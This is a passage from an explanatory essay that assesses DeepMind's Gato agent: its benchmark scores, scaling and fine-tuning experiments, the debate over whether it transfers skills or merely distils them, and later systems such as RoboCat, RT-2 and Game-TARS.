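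|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 58.0 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 39.3 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 39.3 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 87.8 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| Average | 50.2 | 49.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

Gato made 200 attempts with each group of unseen shapes, or 1,000 in all. Its lead of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. The two systems performed about equally well, even though Gato had also learned hundreds of unrelated tasks. On this task, unlike on Atari, sharing one network across tasks did not measurably reduce performance.

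The results for seen shapes come from an earlier version of Gato's architecture, not from the network that produced the other scores. The averages are again close, but the earlier version was much worse with group 1 and much better with group 5.

BC-IMP was a modest baseline. For the unseen shapes, Lee, Devin and colleagues trained it on recordings from an early agent that succeeded only 32.6% of the time on the test groups. BC-IMP could outperform that agent because it copied only the successful attempts, much as Gato's return filter removed poor episodes. Another of their networks, CRR-IMP, also learned from the failures, using a value function to give more weight to actions that led to better results than usual. It succeeded 55.6% of the time with unseen shapes and 81.6% with seen ones.

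A conventional control program tuned for the five test groups succeeded 51.2% of the time, about the same as Gato with unseen shapes. Gato was not tuned for these groups, and it worked from camera images and the arm's position readings.

### Conversation and captions

Reed and colleagues gave examples of Gato's text and captions but no scores. Its replies were usually relevant, but the researchers described them as often superficial or factually wrong. In their paper's opening illustration, Gato correctly names Paris as the capital of France, but Malay Mail mentions another exchange in which it answered Marseille. When a user asked for a poem, Gato replied that it didn't know exactly what to write.

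The researchers picked the conversations by hand, so typical ones may have been worse, but for captions they showed the first three that Gato generated for each picture. Some were good, such as "A man surfing in the ocean as the sun sets". Another listed three giraffes, some grass and some bushes without forming a sentence.

Gato had little opportunity to learn facts because text was only a small part of its training mix. It was also a far smaller network than GPT-3, so the shortage of text does not fully explain its weak factual knowledge. JAT, which is smaller still, completed "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book". JAT's text was generally grammatical, like Gato's, but had little content.

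Reed and colleagues expected a larger model to converse better. This was a safer prediction than the one about Atari, because language models had been improving with size for years.

### Three sizes of Gato

Reed and colleagues tested the effect of size by training networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights on the same mixture of tasks. They averaged the expert scores within each control domain, then averaged across domains so that DeepMind Lab would not dominate the result. The larger networks did significantly better after the same number of training tokens.

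This shows that Gato's size was still limiting its average performance. It is much weaker evidence of how a network ten or a hundred times larger would perform, because very different curves can fit three points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three networks had scored 45, 56 and 62. A curve that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size fits these scores to within one point, and predicts about 77 for a network ten times larger than Gato and 92 for one a hundred times larger. A curve that levels off at 80 fits equally well but predicts 70 and 74.

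Comparing the networks after equal numbers of tokens also gives the larger ones an advantage, because they use more computation per token. The smaller networks could have trained on more data with the same amount of computation. Kong and colleagues thought the gains from Gato and the model for 41 Atari games were small for the number of weights added, and did not consider this an efficient way to scale.

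An average across domains also does not show which domains improved. Gato's Atari score could have stayed low at all three sizes while its scores in other domains rose. In that case, the curves would not support the idea that a larger network would match the Atari specialist.

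## Whether Gato's skills carried over to new tasks

Reed and colleagues tested whether a broadly trained agent could learn new tasks with little extra data by keeping four tasks out of the training data and measuring how quickly Gato learned them.

### Four held-out tasks

Each task came from a different domain. In cartpole swing-up, from the Control Suite, a cart must move back and forth until the pole hanging from it swings upright, then keep the pole balanced. In assembly, from Meta-World, a simulated arm picks up a part and fits it over a peg. In a DeepMind Lab task, the player must collect green apples before a gold one. In the Atari game Boxing, two boxers seen from above score points by landing punches.

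Reed and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task, using between 1 and 1,000 recorded episodes. To find out which kinds of pretraining (the training a network has before fine-tuning) were useful, they compared four starting points:

- a network pretrained on all of Gato's data
- a network pretrained only on the new task's domain, such as other Atari games for Boxing
- a network pretrained only on text and images, with no control data
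- an untrained network

DeepMind had to train several networks from scratch to test whether Gato's skills carried over to new tasks, so it used the 364-million-parameter version, which is less than a third the size of the full model.

| Task | All data, compared with same domain only | Text and images only, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly | Slightly better | Worse |
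| Collecting apples | No difference | Better |
| Boxing | Both worse than no pretraining | Worse |

The cartpole and assembly results are the best evidence that broad training helped. The advantage of using all the data was small for assembly, but it appeared at every number of demonstrations. The benefit in both tasks probably came from the other control data, since neither task uses images and pretraining on text and images alone did not help. Some of that data was closely related to the new tasks. Modular RL, for example, has simulated bodies much like those in the Control Suite. The experiment added all the other domains at once, so it can't show which mattered.

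On the apple task, pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19. Other data could hardly have improved the score, so the tie is only weak evidence that such data wouldn't help on a harder task. Pretraining on text and images did work better than no pretraining. Reed and colleagues suggest that the 3D worlds look natural enough for a network to reuse what it learned from captioned photographs.

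Transfer was worst on Boxing, where the network without pretraining beat every pretrained one. Reed and colleagues think the game's images were too unlike the rest of the data. They also point to earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy. Lee, Nachum and colleagues had more success when they pretrained on 41 Atari games and fine-tuned on five others. However, their baseline without pretraining was a CQL agent, not their own network trained from scratch. One game is too few to settle whether Gato's method can transfer within Atari.

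### How demanding the test was

Reed and colleagues asked whether Gato could efficiently solve "a completely new task". The tasks they chose were new to Gato but came from domains it had already trained on. For example, the Control Suite has other tasks that use the same cart and pole, so Gato may already have learned to balance the pole before it had to swing the pole up.

A harder test would leave out a whole domain, for example by pretraining on everything except Atari and then fine-tuning on Boxing. None of the four starting points does this. The closest is the network pretrained on text and images with no control data, which beat the untrained network on only one task.

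The demonstrations for the new tasks came from specialist agents that DeepMind had already trained on them. Reed and colleagues drew the fine-tuning episodes from the 2,000 with the highest returns. Fine-tuning Gato saves work only if good demonstrations are easier to obtain than a trained specialist, which is more likely when a person can provide them.

The scoring method also made the results look better than they were. During fine-tuning, the researchers tested the network every 100 training steps with 10 runs, averaged each set of five consecutive tests, and reported the highest average. If a network succeeded half the time throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, chance alone would typically raise its highest average to around 65%. The researchers scored all four starting points this way, so the method affects the comparisons less than the scores themselves. Choosing the best moment to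 stop also requires many runs in the environment, and someone with only a few demonstrations of a real robot task might not be able to do that many.

### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a new task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. If Gato had been able to learn an unfamiliar task from a demonstration in its prompt, fine-tuning might have been unnecessary.

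Reed and colleagues report that in early tests on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a demonstration than without one. They attributed this to its short context window. In a game where 46 timesteps fit in the window, a demonstration covers about three seconds of play at 15 decisions a second, the usual rate in Atari research, while a match in the Atari game Boxing lasts two minutes.

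A longer context window might not have been enough. In *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, a policy with Gato's architecture could not control an unfamiliar body even after receiving a demonstration of optimal movement. Gato's training data may be part of the reason. Its prompts always came from training tasks, so Gato could use them to recognise which familiar task to perform and rarely had to work out a new one.

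### Fine-tuning on the robot

Gato's most impressive results came from the block-stacking robot. In one test, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on recordings of another agent stacking the five groups of shapes that were missing from the main training data. After 10 episodes, Gato matched that agent in simulation and on the real robot. It did better after 100 or 1,000 episodes, but its performance fell slightly with 5,000.

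Gato already stacked these shapes successfully about half the time before any fine-tuning, so the 10 episodes improved an existing skill. The paper calls the other agent an expert, but that agent had learned to stack using different shapes and was not the best system available. The approach was not new either, since Lee, Devin and colleagues had already fine-tuned networks on recordings of the same robot.

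The larger of Gato's three versions generally needed fewer demonstrations in simulation, and the 79-million-weight version did clearly worse than the other two. The 364-million-weight version got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode, because it fitted that episode too closely.

In the other test, Reed and colleagues changed the goal from stacking red on blue to stacking blue on green. A person used a 3D mouse to guide the real arm through 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A behaviour cloning model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. This model usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

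Chance can't explain a gap that large. Some of it may come from simulated demonstrations of the new task, which the researchers added to Gato's fine-tuning data because they improved its performance. Most of it probably comes from pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show whether Gato needed the games, captions and conversations in its pretraining data, because that data also included many recordings of the same arm gripping and stacking objects.

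An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that those recordings were what mattered. Reed and colleagues repeated the test with unfamiliar shapes in simulation, using 364-million-weight networks with different pretraining. The network pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. After one fine-tuning episode, it matched a CRR agent that had trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, and it did better with more episodes. A network pretrained on control data without text also beat the one pretrained on the full mixture, both before fine-tuning and when there was plenty of fine-tuning data.

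### The argument that Gato only distils

Oliver Sourbut wrote *Gato's Generalisation* to play devil's advocate against what he saw as exaggerated reactions to the paper. He did not consider Gato to be progress towards a general agent. In his reading, fine-tuning is fast when the pretraining data include closely related tasks, slow when they do not, and slower still when they include distracting ones.

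Sourbut's rule fits the stacking results well, but not all of the four held-out tasks. Adding data from other domains improved the results on cartpole and assembly, whereas Sourbut describes the effect of unrelated data as neutral or harmful. Pretraining on other Atari games hurt performance on boxing, even though the rule implies that such closely related data should help. Tasks in the same domain can have little in common that a network can reuse.

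Another critic compared Gato to a cloud storage drive full of specialist policies, with a short script that loads the right one for each task. DeepMind had to produce Gato's demonstrators before it could train Gato. Someone with a new task could skip Gato and fine-tune the specialist closest to that task. This would usually take less compute, because the specialist is smaller and nobody has to train Gato's large network first.

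The comparison is a good one because it identifies what a generalist has to beat. The drive would need only about 300 programs, fewer than Gato's task count suggests, because DeepMind Lab and BabyAI each had a single demonstrator. The programs could also be small. Sourbut notes that DeepMind's 2013 system DQN learned each Atari game by trial and error with a network of roughly a million weights. Fifty-one such networks would have about 5% as many weights as Gato. But DQN played much less well than Gato's Muesli demonstrators, which probably needed larger networks.

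Reed and colleagues did not test fine-tuning the nearest specialist on the held-out tasks. The closest substitute is their network pretrained on a single domain. Compared with the network pretrained on the full mixture, it did worse on cartpole and assembly, equally well on the apple task, and better on stacking. These mixed results contradict the broad claim that Gato's transfer results were almost entirely negative, but they give a practitioner little reason to train on hundreds of tasks before fine-tuning on one.

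### When the demonstrators cannot be reused

Storing the original policies on a drive works only if someone has them and can run them. The demonstrator may instead be a person, a search program that takes too long to choose each move, or an agent that was deleted after its recordings were saved. Some demonstrators also depend on information available only in a simulator, such as the exact position of every object. A network trained on their recordings may be able to act without it.

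These are good reasons to want a method like Gato's, but they apply to only a small part of Gato's control data. DeepMind trained most of the demonstrators itself, so it could have kept and reused them. The BabyAI bot is a clear exception because it needs to see the whole grid. Gato's conversations and captions were written by people, who can't be saved and reused like trained agents.

The blue-on-green test better shows how the method could be used, because no specialist existed to copy and a person provided the demonstrations in less than three hours. Fine-tuning a separately stored red-on-blue policy on the same 500 demonstrations might still have worked as well. The appendix experiment makes this plausible, although it used a different task.

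Fine-tuning Gato separately for four tasks also produces four sets of weights, much like the collection of specialists that Gato was meant to replace. A network can also lose old skills as it learns a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the comments on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, one reader thought that learning a new task would therefore require retraining on everything. Gwern replied that developers can fine-tune the existing network and mix in some of the old recordings, which are cheap to store. That would preserve a single network, but Reed and colleagues tested fine-tuning one task at a time.

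### Whether a copy can outperform the original

The explainer argued that scaling alone would not let Gato outperform its experts, because Gato learned by imitating them. Gwern called this a common mistake, because a trained network can leave out an expert's occasional random errors, and a network that learns from several experts can combine their strengths.

Whether random errors disappear depends on how the network chooses its actions. Suppose a game requires 20 correct button presses and the demonstrator gets each one right 95% of the time, so it wins about 36% of games. A network that has learned these probabilities perfectly will win every game if it always presses the most probable button. But Gato picks its actions at random according to the probabilities, so it would err just as often as the demonstrator and also win about 36% of games.

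Gato's return filter changes this by keeping only the wins when a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Every button press in those games is correct, so a network that copies them will win nearly every time. Imitation can therefore far outperform the demonstrator in a task like this, where success depends on avoiding mistakes. As with the earlier gamble, the filter doesn't help if the wins came from luck.

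Combining the strengths of different demonstrators is harder for Gato. Most of its tasks had one demonstrator, though it was recorded at different stages of its training. The filter also keeps or rejects whole episodes, so it cannot take a good opening from a game that ended badly. Gwern also suggests asking the model for a high reward, but Gato received no reward input in its main training.

Gwern also points out that Gato scored at least 100, the demonstrator's level, on about a third of its tasks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network exactly as good as its demonstrator would score above 100 about half the time by chance. Most of these tasks were also in 3D simulated worlds, where the demonstrator had not trained on most of the levels. The robot test is better evidence, since fine-tuned Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes more reliably than the agent that made the recordings.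 It was also the only test in which Reed and colleagues conditioned the model on return.

These results show that an imitator can do better than its demonstrators. They don't show that Gato could invent a strategy that none of its recordings contained. They also do little to weaken the distillation argument, because a specialist trained on the same filtered recordings could improve in the same way, as BC-IMP did.

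### Whether transfer would grow with size

People who took Gato more seriously often conceded that its transfer was weak. Some thought strong transfer would have been surprising in such a small model, and expected it to appear as developers added weights and tasks. Gwern compared Gato to OpenAI's early language models GPT-1 and GPT-2, which often performed worse than specialised systems but improved greatly in larger versions. On this view, Gato's successors mattered more, and ambiguous transfer in a small model was weak evidence of how they would perform.

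The critic who proposed the storage drive agreed that transfer might improve with size, but said that almost everything does. A developer with the same budget could train an equally large network on a smaller, more relevant set of tasks. Gato's approach is worthwhile only if training on unrelated tasks eventually helps more than spending the same budget on relevant ones.

We can write the quantity in dispute as

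gain from other domains = score after pretraining on all data − score after pretraining on the same domain.

For the 364-million-weight network, transfer was positive on cartpole and assembly, about zero on the apple task and negative on stacking. If the argument from scale is right, transfer should increase as networks grow. Reed and colleagues compared pretraining data at only one network size, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

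In DeepMind's fine-tuning test with three sizes of Gato, the larger networks adapted to new shapes with fewer demonstrations. But all three had trained on the full mixture of data. Larger networks trained only on stacking might have improved just as much or more, in which case the benefit of training on other domains would not have grown with size.

Gwern went further and wrote that even at this small scale, the past failures of multi-task learning had largely vanished. The claim had some basis. A few years earlier, training one network on several Atari games at once had often made it worse at each game unless researchers used special techniques. Gato trained stably on hundreds of tasks without them. But its Atari scores were still well below those of the Atari specialist, so sharing one network across tasks still hurt performance.

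Gato's results are also weak evidence about whether transformers can use text to learn a task faster. Another reader of the explainer observed that a person who has read a forklift manual will learn to drive a forklift faster, and took the results as a sign that transformers probably can't use text this way. But apart from BabyAI's written instructions, little of Gato's training connected language with control, and no one gave it a manual for Boxing or assembly.

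### The experiments Sourbut asked for

Sourbut listed several experiments that could settle parts of the dispute. Without access to Gato, outside researchers have had to study most of these questions in other models.

He wanted more held-out tasks, including more than one Atari game and some tasks truly unlike the training data, and wrote that success on the latter would substantially change his mind. Lee, Nachum and colleagues tested a model on five held-out Atari games, which partly meets the first request, but their model was return-conditioned and had trained only on Atari.

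He also asked how Gato compared with its demonstrators in number of weights and computation per action. If Gato needed less of either, it would be valuable as a distillation method even without transfer. He expected the comparison to be unfavorable to Gato. The figures for DQN support this expectation, but DQN was not one of the demonstrators.

Sourbut suspected that text and images helped on the apple task almost entirely because the network learned to process images. To investigate why they helped, he suggested two further experiments, pretraining one network without any images and another without images or control data. A competing explanation, which he calls "burn-in", is that almost any training might move a network's weights from their random starting values to values from which it learns faster. The existing results count against this as a general explanation, because burn-in should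 have helped on every task. Pretraining on text and images brought no benefit on cartpole and did harm on assembly, neither of which involves images.

The remaining proposals involved examining the network's internals. Sourbut guessed that Gato detects a signature for each task, such as the layout of its observations, and then handles different tasks largely separately, much as a script on the storage drive would. He suggested measuring how early in the network a simple classifier could identify the task, then searching for internal signals that switch between tasks.

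Reed and colleagues took Gato's internal representations for 11 tasks from a single depth in the middle of the network, averaged them over short stretches of each episode and plotted them in two dimensions. Episodes from the same task formed clear clusters, and related tasks were near one another. Even cartpole swing-up, which the network had never trained on, appeared beside another Control Suite task.

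The plot supports the idea that Gato recognises tasks. But any competent policy has to distinguish Boxing from block stacking, so even a network that shared most of its skills across tasks could produce the same clusters. Researchers could test whether Gato handles the tasks separately by disabling parts of the network that are active in one task and checking whether performance on others also falls.

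Later robotics research measured transfer more directly. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023) counts RoboCat's data on how much transfer to expect between tasks, and its experiments on network size, as part of the project's scientific contribution.

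## Whether a larger Gato would be enough: robots and games since 2022

On 14 May 2022, two days after DeepMind announced Gato, Nando de Freitas wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas, who had overseen the project, was answering an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web that compared Gato to a console with 600 games stored on it. The "game" was the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence.

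He qualified the slogan in the same thread, writing that models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster at sampling, with smarter memory, more kinds of data and "innovative data". He thought that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that they still needed research. He considered philosophy about symbols unnecessary because large networks had no trouble creating and manipulating symbols. DeepMind had already run into two of the problems with Gato, which had a short memory and had to be small enough to run at the speed a real robot needs.

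The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, granted that de Freitas's list went beyond bigger models, but objected that it contained almost nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. He argued that large networks still made baffling mistakes of kinds critics had described in 1988, and that success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. Marcus also quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation.

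The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 17 May that scaling was necessary but not sufficient. He argued that machines still could not learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, or predict the effects of a series of actions well enough to plan. A longer version of his post, reproduced in Choe (2022), *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, mentions people who put their faith in "a giant transformer trained on sequences of tokenized inputs". That is a fair description of a scaled-up Gato, and LeCun's objection applies well to it, because DeepMind had trained Gato to predict actions and words but not the effects of those actions.

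Data on actions was also scarce. Language models learn from text already on the web, but nobody had collected anything comparable for actions. Reed and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested several sources, including logs from online games, records of human drivers, and simulators in which trained agents could generate as much data as needed. They also suggested online video, which is plentiful but usually lacks a record of the actions taken. A recording of someone playing a racing game, for example, shows the car turning but not which key the player pressed.

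### Predictions for Gatos up to 1,000 times larger

In an online discussion of the paper, one participant asked what Gatos 10, 100 and 1,000 times bigger could do if the training data grew in size and variety by the same factor. The smallest would have about 12 billion weights, 5 trillion training tokens and 6,000 tasks. The largest would have 1.2 trillion weights, more than 500 trillion tokens and 600,000 tasks.

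The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a Gato with ten times as many of both would need about 100 times as much computation. Lennart Heim estimated that the original training run cost about $50,000. Based on that estimate and at the same prices, runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many weights and tokens would cost about $5 million, $500 million and $50 billion.

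Another participant was 95% sure that nobody would build the version 100 times larger, and 99.9% sure about the one 1,000 times larger, because it would be too hard to produce and developers would need a method that got its data another way. They gave the largest version, if built, a 50% chance of being able to handle, or at least quickly learn, almost any problem on the scale of its training problems. They expected larger Gatos to improve steadily until other methods, which could plan and experiment, overtook them. The participant who had asked the question guessed that something close to AGI would need about 1,000 times Gato's scale, but was very unsure.

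The forum discussion *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* followed a remark by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the company was scaling Gato up. One forecaster gave a 75% chance that "Gato II" would have between 5 and 50 billion weights and a context window two to four times as long as Gato's, and a 75% chance that it would involve no significant new algorithms. They gave a 70% chance of clear transfer, meaning that on most tasks it would outperform a copy trained on that task alone with the same amount of task data. They were 90% sure that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people do. Another forecaster expected a much larger model of 50 to 200 billion weights if it appeared within four months, but gave similar odds on transfer and new games.

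### RoboCat keeps the network and narrows the data

RoboCat, DeepMind's closest published successor to Gato, also had 1.18 billion weights, and several of Gato's developers, including Scott Reed, worked on it. The team dropped the games, conversations and captions and trained it only on robot arms. It learned 240 tasks, and the researchers kept another 13 for fine-tuning. The arms, some simulated and some real, stacked blocks, built towers, lifted fruit and fitted gears onto pegs with a tolerance of one millimetre.

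RoboCat receives a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl, at every timestep, whereas Gato received a demonstration at the start. This also let DeepMind train RoboCat on failed attempts. If a robot was supposed to stack one block on another but left it alongside, the recording still shows how to put one block beside another, so the researchers could use its last image as the goal. Gato's return filter would have discarded that recording. Like return conditioning, this method can still train the model on actions that succeeded only by luck, such as when a block happened to tumble into place.

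The other main change was practice. For each new task, a person guided the arm through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the network on them. The copy then practised on real robots, and a second network was used to detect which attempts succeeded. That network had been trained on recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. The practice recordings were added to the training data for the next version of the generalist. The robots alternated between tasks that undo each other, such as putting a gear on a peg and taking it off, so that nobody had to tidy up after each attempt.

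DeepMind tested the value of practice by training two networks of 364 million weights on the same human demonstrations and adding practice recordings for one of them. That network did better on all four new tasks, three of which involved lifting fruit and one stacking blocks. The procedure resembles the repeated training on a model's own games that Douglas and colleagues studied, but the RoboCat team reported only one round. The network still learned by imitation and did not learn while acting.

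On the block-stacking test with familiar shapes, RoboCat succeeded 80% of the time on average, Gato 78% and the specialist BC-IMP 79%. RoboCat and Gato differed much more on some groups of objects. RoboCat beat Gato 87% to 58% on the group whose red object has sloping sides, but lost 68% to 96% on the group whose red object is almost a cylinder.

The gap was larger on Gato's hardest robot test, stacking blue on green. A version of RoboCat trained on fewer tasks, all of which involved building something, succeeded 88% of the time after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations that Gato had used, compared with Gato's 60%. With only 100 demonstrations, it succeeded 82% of the time. The comparison favours RoboCat somewhat, because Gato had never trained on these shapes, though Gato also had simulated demonstrations of the new task. The final RoboCat generalist, one network trained on this task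 along with all the others, succeeded only 45% of the time, about half as often as the fine-tuned version.

RoboCat could also learn to use a new body. The researchers fine-tuned it on an arm with a three-fingered hand, which has twice as many controllable movements as any arm in its training data. RoboCat lifted a gear in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. Recording 1,000 demonstrations would take about five and a half hours at the rate of Gato's blue-on-green demonstrations. Some other tasks remained very difficult, such as fitting the pieces of a toddler's shape-sorting toy into their holes, which RoboCat did only 13% of the time even after 1,000 demonstrations.

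These results show that better-chosen data can improve a network of Gato's size. They also give some evidence that size matters. A 364-million-weight RoboCat stacked blocks about as well as the full version in simulation but was much worse at building towers. DeepMind did not test a RoboCat larger than the full version in these experiments.

JAT, the open model by Gallouédec and colleagues, kept Gato's wide range of tasks, which RoboCat did not. But it is much smaller than Gato, so it also doesn't show what would happen if Gato were simply scaled up.

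### Sharing recordings between different bodies

If no single laboratory has enough robot data, laboratories can pool what they have. The Open X-Embodiment project combined existing recordings from many kinds of robot arm into one collection. This is difficult because the robots differ in both their sensors and their controls, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) explains. A command that closes the gripper on one arm may have no equivalent on another.

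Gato turned every robot's commands into tokens and relied on the network to infer which body it was controlling. Hoepner and colleagues tried a different approach in BabyAI, a grid world that was also one of Gato's tasks. They created eight types of agent that see the same grid but have different moves. For example, one can only turn and step forward, while another can step diagonally. They pooled recordings from six of the types and kept the other two for testing.

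Their system uses two kinds of network. A shared planner receives an instruction such as "go to the red ball" and generates the next three observations, which show what the grid should look like after each step. Each type of agent then has its own small network, called an inverse dynamics model, which infers which of the agent's moves would turn one observation into the next. This model needs little data, so each agent's own recordings are enough to train it, while the planner learns from the recordings of all the agents.

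The planner needs information about what each agent can do. If it plans a diagonal step for an agent that can't move diagonally, the small network has no correct move to choose, and the agent may behave unpredictably. Hoepner and colleagues tried giving the planner an agent's identity, a list of its available moves, or a short recording in which it makes each move once. An identity is useless for an agent the planner hasn't seen in training, but a list or a recording might still help.

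Pooling the agents' data improved task completion by up to 42.20% over a policy trained on one agent's recordings. It also helped the shared planner more than it helped ordinary imitation with a separate output layer for each agent. This is clear evidence of transfer, but between agents that perform the same tasks in the same grid world. Hoepner and colleagues also deliberately kept each agent's dataset small, and data from other agents helps most when an agent has little of its own.

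A planner of this kind has to predict observations, which LeCun wanted and Gato's training did not require. It may also help with the shortage of recorded actions, since it can learn from video alone. OpenAI's VPT had already used inverse dynamics to learn from online Minecraft videos. In this method, a network trained on a modest number of recordings with known key presses guesses the key presses in a much larger collection of ordinary video, which can then be used for behaviour cloning.

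### Robots that start with a vision-language model

Gato began with random weights, so it had to learn everything in training, from the meaning of "bowl" to how to move an elbow. Hoepner and colleagues regard training from scratch as a bottleneck because it takes so much computation. Many developers now start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of text and images, and train it to act.

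There are two ways to connect such a model to a robot. Google's PaLM-E works as a planner, writing instructions in words, such as to take a bag of chips out of a drawer, while a separate controller moves the arm. RT-2, another Google system, controls the robot directly. Its developers wrote robot actions as tokens and trained two existing vision-language models on them together with other data, so that each could answer a question about a picture or output a movement.

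RT-2 is the closer of the two to Gato because it also treats movements as tokens for the model to predict. But Gato learned language, vision and control at the same time, while RT-2's underlying models had already learned language and vision before they were trained on robot data. This division seems sensible, since knowledge of what objects are called and what they look like is much easier to collect from the web than with robot arms.

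If a robot built this way can pick up an object that appears in none of its robot recordings, it probably learned about the object from text and images. That would be transfer from language and vision to control, which barely appeared in Gato's tests. But it would not show that learning Atari games helps with stacking blocks, or that learning to stack blocks improves conversation.

By late 2026, some researchers were training world-action models, which Zhu describes as learning both to choose actions and to predict what will be observed next, often within one network. This amounts to removing Gato's mask from the observations. The model can then learn to predict from ordinary video and to act from the scarcer recordings that include actions. Zhu still lists generalisation across different bodies, larger supplies of data and the best way to represent actions among the field's open problems.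 A robot model in 2026 might therefore share Gato's ambition, and even its tokens, while the question Gato raised about bodies and tasks remained open.

### A game agent with a keyboard and mouse

Games avoid the problem of different bodies because a person can play almost any computer game with the same keyboard and mouse. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, criticises Gato for needing separate ways to tokenise actions in different domains. Game-TARS has three basic actions: moving the mouse by some distance, clicking a button and pressing one or more keys. DeepMind's earlier SIMA agent also used a keyboard and mouse to follow instructions in 3D games, though mostly in short tasks.

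ByteDance began with a vision-language model and trained it further on about 526 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as Gato was trained on. The main version tested activates about 2.5 billion weights for each token, plus a vision network with 632 million. The data included more than 20,000 hours of recorded play, along with images, questions and answers, and recordings of agents writing code or using software.

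Some of the players said their thoughts aloud. Software transcribed their speech, a language model cleaned up the transcript, and the researchers matched each thought to the action that followed it. Game-TARS learned from this data to write a thought before some of its actions. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, about 30 times as many as Gato's. When old screens no longer fit, it discards the images and keeps the thoughts, so it can retain a record of more than 2,000 steps.

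Small delays in the recordings paired players' actions with slightly later screens, so a screen might already show the effect of the key press that the model was supposed to predict. A model trained on this data could learn to recognise an action from its result, which is useless when it has to choose the action itself. The researchers corrected the timing by comparing the cursor's path on the screen with the recorded mouse movements.

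Another problem came from repetition. A player who walks across a field holds down one key for many steps, and more than 90% of the recorded actions simply repeated the one before. A model can score well by copying its last action without learning when to change it. ByteDance reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1),

where k is the number of steps in a row, including the present one, with the same action. The first step counts fully, the second half as much and the third a quarter. However long the player holds the key, the weights add up to less than 2.

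This made Game-TARS play better, although it predicted recorded actions less accurately. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 47% overall but rose from 12% to 39% on the steps where the action changed. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains on other kinds of task. Reed and colleagues had noticed that Gato's prediction loss was a poor guide to its performance, and the Game-TARS result shows one way this can happen.

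Game-TARS also had to handle games with unfamiliar keys. During later training, the researchers randomly changed the keys in the recordings and stated the new ones in the prompt. If the prompt said that X moved the player forward, the model had to press X instead of the usual W. Other prompts included short clips showing what each action did.

More reasoning helped in some games and hurt in others. In Minecraft, a version that wrote no thoughts succeeded 55% of the time, while one that wrote a thought at every step succeeded only 45% of the time. A version that chose when to think reached 63%. In tests based on the shooting game Doom, the model scored highest without thinking, at 13.2, compared with 11.5 for occasional thinking and 7.2 for constant thinking. In the game 2048, which rewards planning, constant thinking more than doubled the score, from 445 to 986.

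In the main Minecraft test, Game-TARS succeeded on 72% of the tasks involving moving around and handling objects, and on 66% of the combat tasks. The best earlier systems in the comparison reached 42% and 32%. Game-TARS had trained on a large amount of Minecraft, although the tasks and starting positions were new.

The tests on unfamiliar games are more relevant to Gato's original hypothesis. Game-TARS played four browser games that were absent from its training data. Its scores were close to those of people who had never played the games, and higher in two of them. The comparison used the model's best score from at least five runs and the best score from a group of at least four people, so it doesn't show how reliable the model was. The researchers also had to pause the games while the model chose its next action, so the difficulty of running a large network fast enough, which had kept Gato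 small, remained.

### What developers kept and what they replaced

The table compares the main systems with Gato.

| System | Kept from Gato | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCat | Network design and size, binned actions, imitation | Robot tasks only; goal images; predicts future images; adds recordings of its own practice |
| JAT | One network for games, simulated robots and text; imitation | Continuous actions instead of bins; a single list of numbers for each observation |
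| RT-2 | One network, actions as tokens, imitation | Starts from pretrained vision-language models |
| Shared planner of Hoepner and colleagues | Learning from many agents' recordings | Predicts observations; a separate small network for each agent chooses the actions |
| Game-TARS | One network, next-token prediction, imitation | Starts from a pretrained model; one keyboard-and-mouse format; written thoughts |

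Imitation has lasted better than the 2022 critics might have expected. The RoboCat paper lists reinforcement learning as future work. Game-TARS has a training stage described as reinforcement fine-tuning, but it judges a thought by whether it leads the model to the action a human player took, and the model gets no reward for winning. Both systems can improve the data they learn from, but they still depend on people or other agents to show them what to do.

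Developers have most clearly abandoned Gato's approach of training from scratch on a mixture of everything. They have also narrowed the range of tasks. In early 2025, nearly three years after Gato's release, Hoepner and colleagues still described it as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, and noted that most general agents were built for one domain, such as robot arms or computer use.

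### How far transfer reaches

There is now good evidence that training on related tasks helps. In DeepMind's tests, the full RoboCat did better than the version trained on fewer tasks, even on the tasks both had learned. Training on lifting fruit and vegetables also helped RoboCat learn more quickly to put fruit in a bowl and take it out. These tasks share arms, objects and movements, so the result is much less surprising than transfer from an Atari game would be.

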